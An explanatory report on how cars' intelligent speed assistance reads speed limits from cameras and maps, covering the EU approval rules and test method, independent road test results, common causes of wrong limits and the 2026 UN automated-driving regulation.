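Maps are weakest at roadworks and after a permanent sign changes. Schwarzer, in *Traffic sign recognition and ISA*, reports that many cars receive new map data only every 18 months. If sign changes are spread evenly over time, a changed limit stays wrong in such a car's map for nine months on average, plus the time the map company needs to record it. With updates every three months, the nine months would fall to six weeks. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating organisation, has awarded extra points since 2023 for updates at least that frequent.

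When the camera and map disagree, the software has to choose between them. In a hypothetical example, a car passes 1,000 speed limit changes. The map is wrong at 50 of them and the camera at 100. The errors are independent, so both are wrong at about 5 changes, only the map at about 45, and only the camera at about 95. The car would make 50 errors if it always followed the map, 100 if it always followed the camera, and about 5 if it picked the correct source whenever there was one.

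No simple rule for prioritising the camera or the map works in every case. Putting the camera first lets the car follow temporary signs at roadworks, but it can also make the car accept a sign on a parallel road. Putting the map first avoids that error but can miss the roadworks signs. Both sources could also be wrong about the same unfamiliar sign if the map company uses automatic sign recognition to build its map.

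### The EU speed-assistance rule

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) makes intelligent speed assistance (ISA) compulsory. ISA alerts drivers when they exceed the speed limit, and some versions also reduce the car's power. The system may get the limit from signs, roadside transmissions, a map or a combination of these. Drivers must be able to switch it off, and it must let them exceed the limit it shows.

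The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the technical requirements for intelligent speed assistance. It has applied to newly approved vehicle types since 6 July 2022. Since 7 July 2024, every car registered for the first time in the EU has needed the system.

The regulation includes a catalogue of each member state's speed signs, with the limit the system should report for cars, vans, buses and lorries. Some signs are explicit and show a number. Others are implicit and stand for a limit without stating it, such as a motorway or town sign, or they cancel a number by striking it through. The table gives the expected limits for cars in three countries.

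| Sign | Belgium | Bulgaria | Czechia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway begins | 120 km/h | 140 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Expressway begins | No such sign | 120 km/h | 110 km/h |
| Residential zone begins | 20 km/h | 20 km/h | 20 km/h |

The correct speed limit can depend on the type of vehicle as well as the country. When a heavy lorry passes a Czech "130" sign, for example, its system should show 80 km/h.

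The system may detect the country automatically or ask the driver to select it. It must keep a manual setting after the car restarts, so a driver who set Bulgaria and later drove into Czechia without changing it could see 140 km/h instead of 130 at a motorway sign. If a limit varies by region within a country, the manufacturer may use the more common one. For example, under the catalogue, the system should show 90 km/h at the end of a Belgian town, but it may show 70 if it identifies the region as one with that limit.

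### How the approval test works

The approval procedure has three tests of whether the system finds the right limit.

1. **Explicit signs.** Testers choose at least three numbered signs, including an electronic one, and keep their positions out of the car's map. The system must show the right limit no later than two seconds after the car passes each sign, which is 72 m at 130 km/h. This test imitates temporary signs at roadworks.
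2. **Implicit signs.** Testers choose at least three signs without a valid number, and the same two-second limit applies. Here the system may use its map, and results from the long drive can replace a separate test.
3. **Road driving.** The car drives a 400 km route with at least 25% of the distance on each of three road types (urban roads, other ordinary roads, and motorways or similar) and at least 15% in darkness. The system must show the right limit over at least 90% of the total distance and 80% on each road type.

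The road score is the distance with the correct limit divided by the total distance that counts, expressed as a percentage:

TP_D = (d_correct / d_total) × 100%

Testers normally leave out stretches where the relevant sign is hidden, missing or ambiguous. They also leave out signs with extra conditions, such as a time of day, type of weather or lane, and implicit limits that a country has changed in the past 12 months. The manufacturer can ask to have these cases counted if its system gets them right. The panels that state extra conditions often carry text in the local language, so the score may omit some of the signs most likely to confuse a system from another country.

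A reading can also count as correct when it differs from the legal limit. For example, if a car shows 90 km/h after leaving a Belgian town in a region where the limit is 70, the distance counts as correct because the reading matches the catalogue's standard value.

The European Commission requires systems to work in every member state, but the 400 km drive can take place in just one. The manufacturer, the testing organisation and the approval authority agree on the route. For the other countries, the manufacturer provides documents in which it identifies difficult situations, analyses how the system handles them and assesses the map's reliability. The testing organisation judges whether these steps are adequate.

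The choice of country could affect the result. A faulty system that always reports 130 km/h after a motorway sign would be correct on a Czech route. On a Belgian route, it would be wrong on motorways until it passed a numbered sign, and it could easily fall below the 80% required for that road type. The manufacturer's documents should reveal such a fault, but the drive in Czechia would not.

Manufacturers must maintain the required reliability for 14 years. If the system depends on a map, they must provide updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years. Yearly updates are better than the 18 months that Schwarzer reports for many cars, but a map can still show an old speed limit for most of a year.

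### Independent road tests

Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* describes a test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation that assesses vehicles for insurers. Thatcham drove three cars a total of about 4,500 miles (7,200 km) over more than three weeks. It measured accuracy over distance, as the EU does, and also recorded whether each car showed the right limit whenever the limit changed.

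| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* adds that Thatcham disregarded delays of up to two seconds, so these errors are not just late readings. All three cars exceeded the EU's overall accuracy threshold of 90%, measured by distance.

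The two scores can differ widely because many errors last only a short distance. For example, if a car gets 50 of the 200 limit changes on a 400 km route wrong, and each error lasts 700 m, it shows the wrong limit for 35 km. It then scores 91% by distance but only 75% at the changes. A long motorway stretch with one limit raises the distance score even though the car has few changes to recognise. The score at changes is more informative for comparing how well cars read signs.

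Thatcham tested the cars in the UK, which the EU's sign catalogue and approval routes do not cover. According to an earlier Auto Express article, the EU rule requiring ISA has no legal force there, although some reports describe the system as mandatory. Manufacturers gave no indication that they would leave it out of British cars, according to the same article. Thatcham's results therefore show how these systems perform in a neighbouring country with its own signs and units, not whether the cars would fail an EU approval test.

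All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist on British roads, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. The low values could come from signs in car parks and on private land, in which case the camera read the number correctly but applied it to the wrong road. Thatcham engineer Yousif Al-Ani recommends filtering out values that are not used in a given market (Awan, 2026, *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*). This would remove a 100 mph reading in Britain but not a mistaken 30 mph reading on a 50 mph road.

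Evidence from other countries is less precise. In German press drives, Schwarzer found that an MG4 was wrong so often that the testers switched the system off, while a BMW iX2 made only one mistake. In Austria, *Assistierte Fahrfunktionen auf Landstraßen* (Atasayar, 2024) reports 262 safety-critical events in about 36 hours of driving on a 236 km route. Sign recognition was among the most common sources of trouble, but lane keeping caused about 40% of the events, and the presentation gives no separate error rate for signs. The cars, roads and measures differ, so these results can't be used to rank countries by difficulty.

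### Misread signs, old maps and implicit limits

The road tests suggest several causes of wrong limits.

| Cause | Reported example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Misread sign | An electronic sign with the sun low in the sky (BMW iX2) | A better camera or recogniser |
| Object that is not a road sign | A symbol on a lorry's tarpaulin | Rules for location, and a map |
| Missed implicit limit | Town signs (Tesla Model Y) | The sign class and the local rule, or a map |
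| Poor map data | Rural roads (Tesla Model Y) | Better map data, or the camera where there is a sign |

Of these, the missed town signs are the most likely to result from national differences. American place-name signs normally set no speed limit, so a system developed mainly for American roads might have no category for town signs, or no rule linking them to a speed limit. Schwarzer does not establish that this is why the Tesla missed the signs.

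Electronic signs are difficult for cameras because their lamps flicker faster than people can see, and a camera may capture an image while some of them are dark. The EU catalogue therefore calls for a refresh rate of at least 1,000 Hz. There may be other causes too. Dron (2018) reports that cars in an Australian trial read fixed metal signs well but struggled with electronic signs in tunnels, even though the road operator found no problem with the refresh rate.

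Published scores cannot show how many errors each of these causes produced, because the dashboard shows only one limit after the software has combined its sources. The MG ZS Hybrid, for example, combines map limits with camera readings, according to Euro NCAP. If such a car shows 70 at a new 50 sign, the camera may have missed the sign, or it may have read 50 and the software used an old map value of 70 instead. To separate these causes, testers would need to record the camera reading, the map value and the sign on the road.

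Euro NCAP is expanding its road checks from 60 miles to about 1,200 miles in at least three European countries, according to Autocar. If it publishes separate results for each country, they could be the first to directly compare the same production cars across countries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has also drafted an *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (IIHS, 2026), which could eventually add figures for US-style signs.

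### The 2026 UN regulation on automated driving

ISA leaves the driver responsible for the car's speed, but a fully automated system has to obey signs and signals itself. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted its first worldwide rules for such systems. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027 and that the rules do not cover assisted driving.

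The forum adopted the same requirements under two international agreements. UNECE (2026) lists the first version as UN Regulation No. 185, which belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's approvals. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) identifies the second version as Global Technical Regulation No. 26. It belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and does not provide for mutual recognition.

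Differences between national signs are important because of mutual recognition. If one country approves an automated car, other parties to the 1958 agreement can accept it without repeating the checks. An approval based only on European roads would be little evidence that the car can recognise Japan's triangular stop sign.

The published summaries and meeting records on UNECE's regulations for automated driving systems (ADS) do not make clear whether a manufacturer must show that its system can handle the signs and signals of each country where it is used. The records accompanying UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describe rules that rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring after sale than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough.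 The rules also provide for checking compliance with traffic law in simulation, on test tracks and in road trials, according to *ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International*.

The draft guidance also covers the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to drive. If a manufacturer includes Japanese public roads in that domain, a convincing safety case should show that the system can read Japanese signs and signals. This is an inference from the guidance's general approach, which does not establish a specific requirement to test every national sign.
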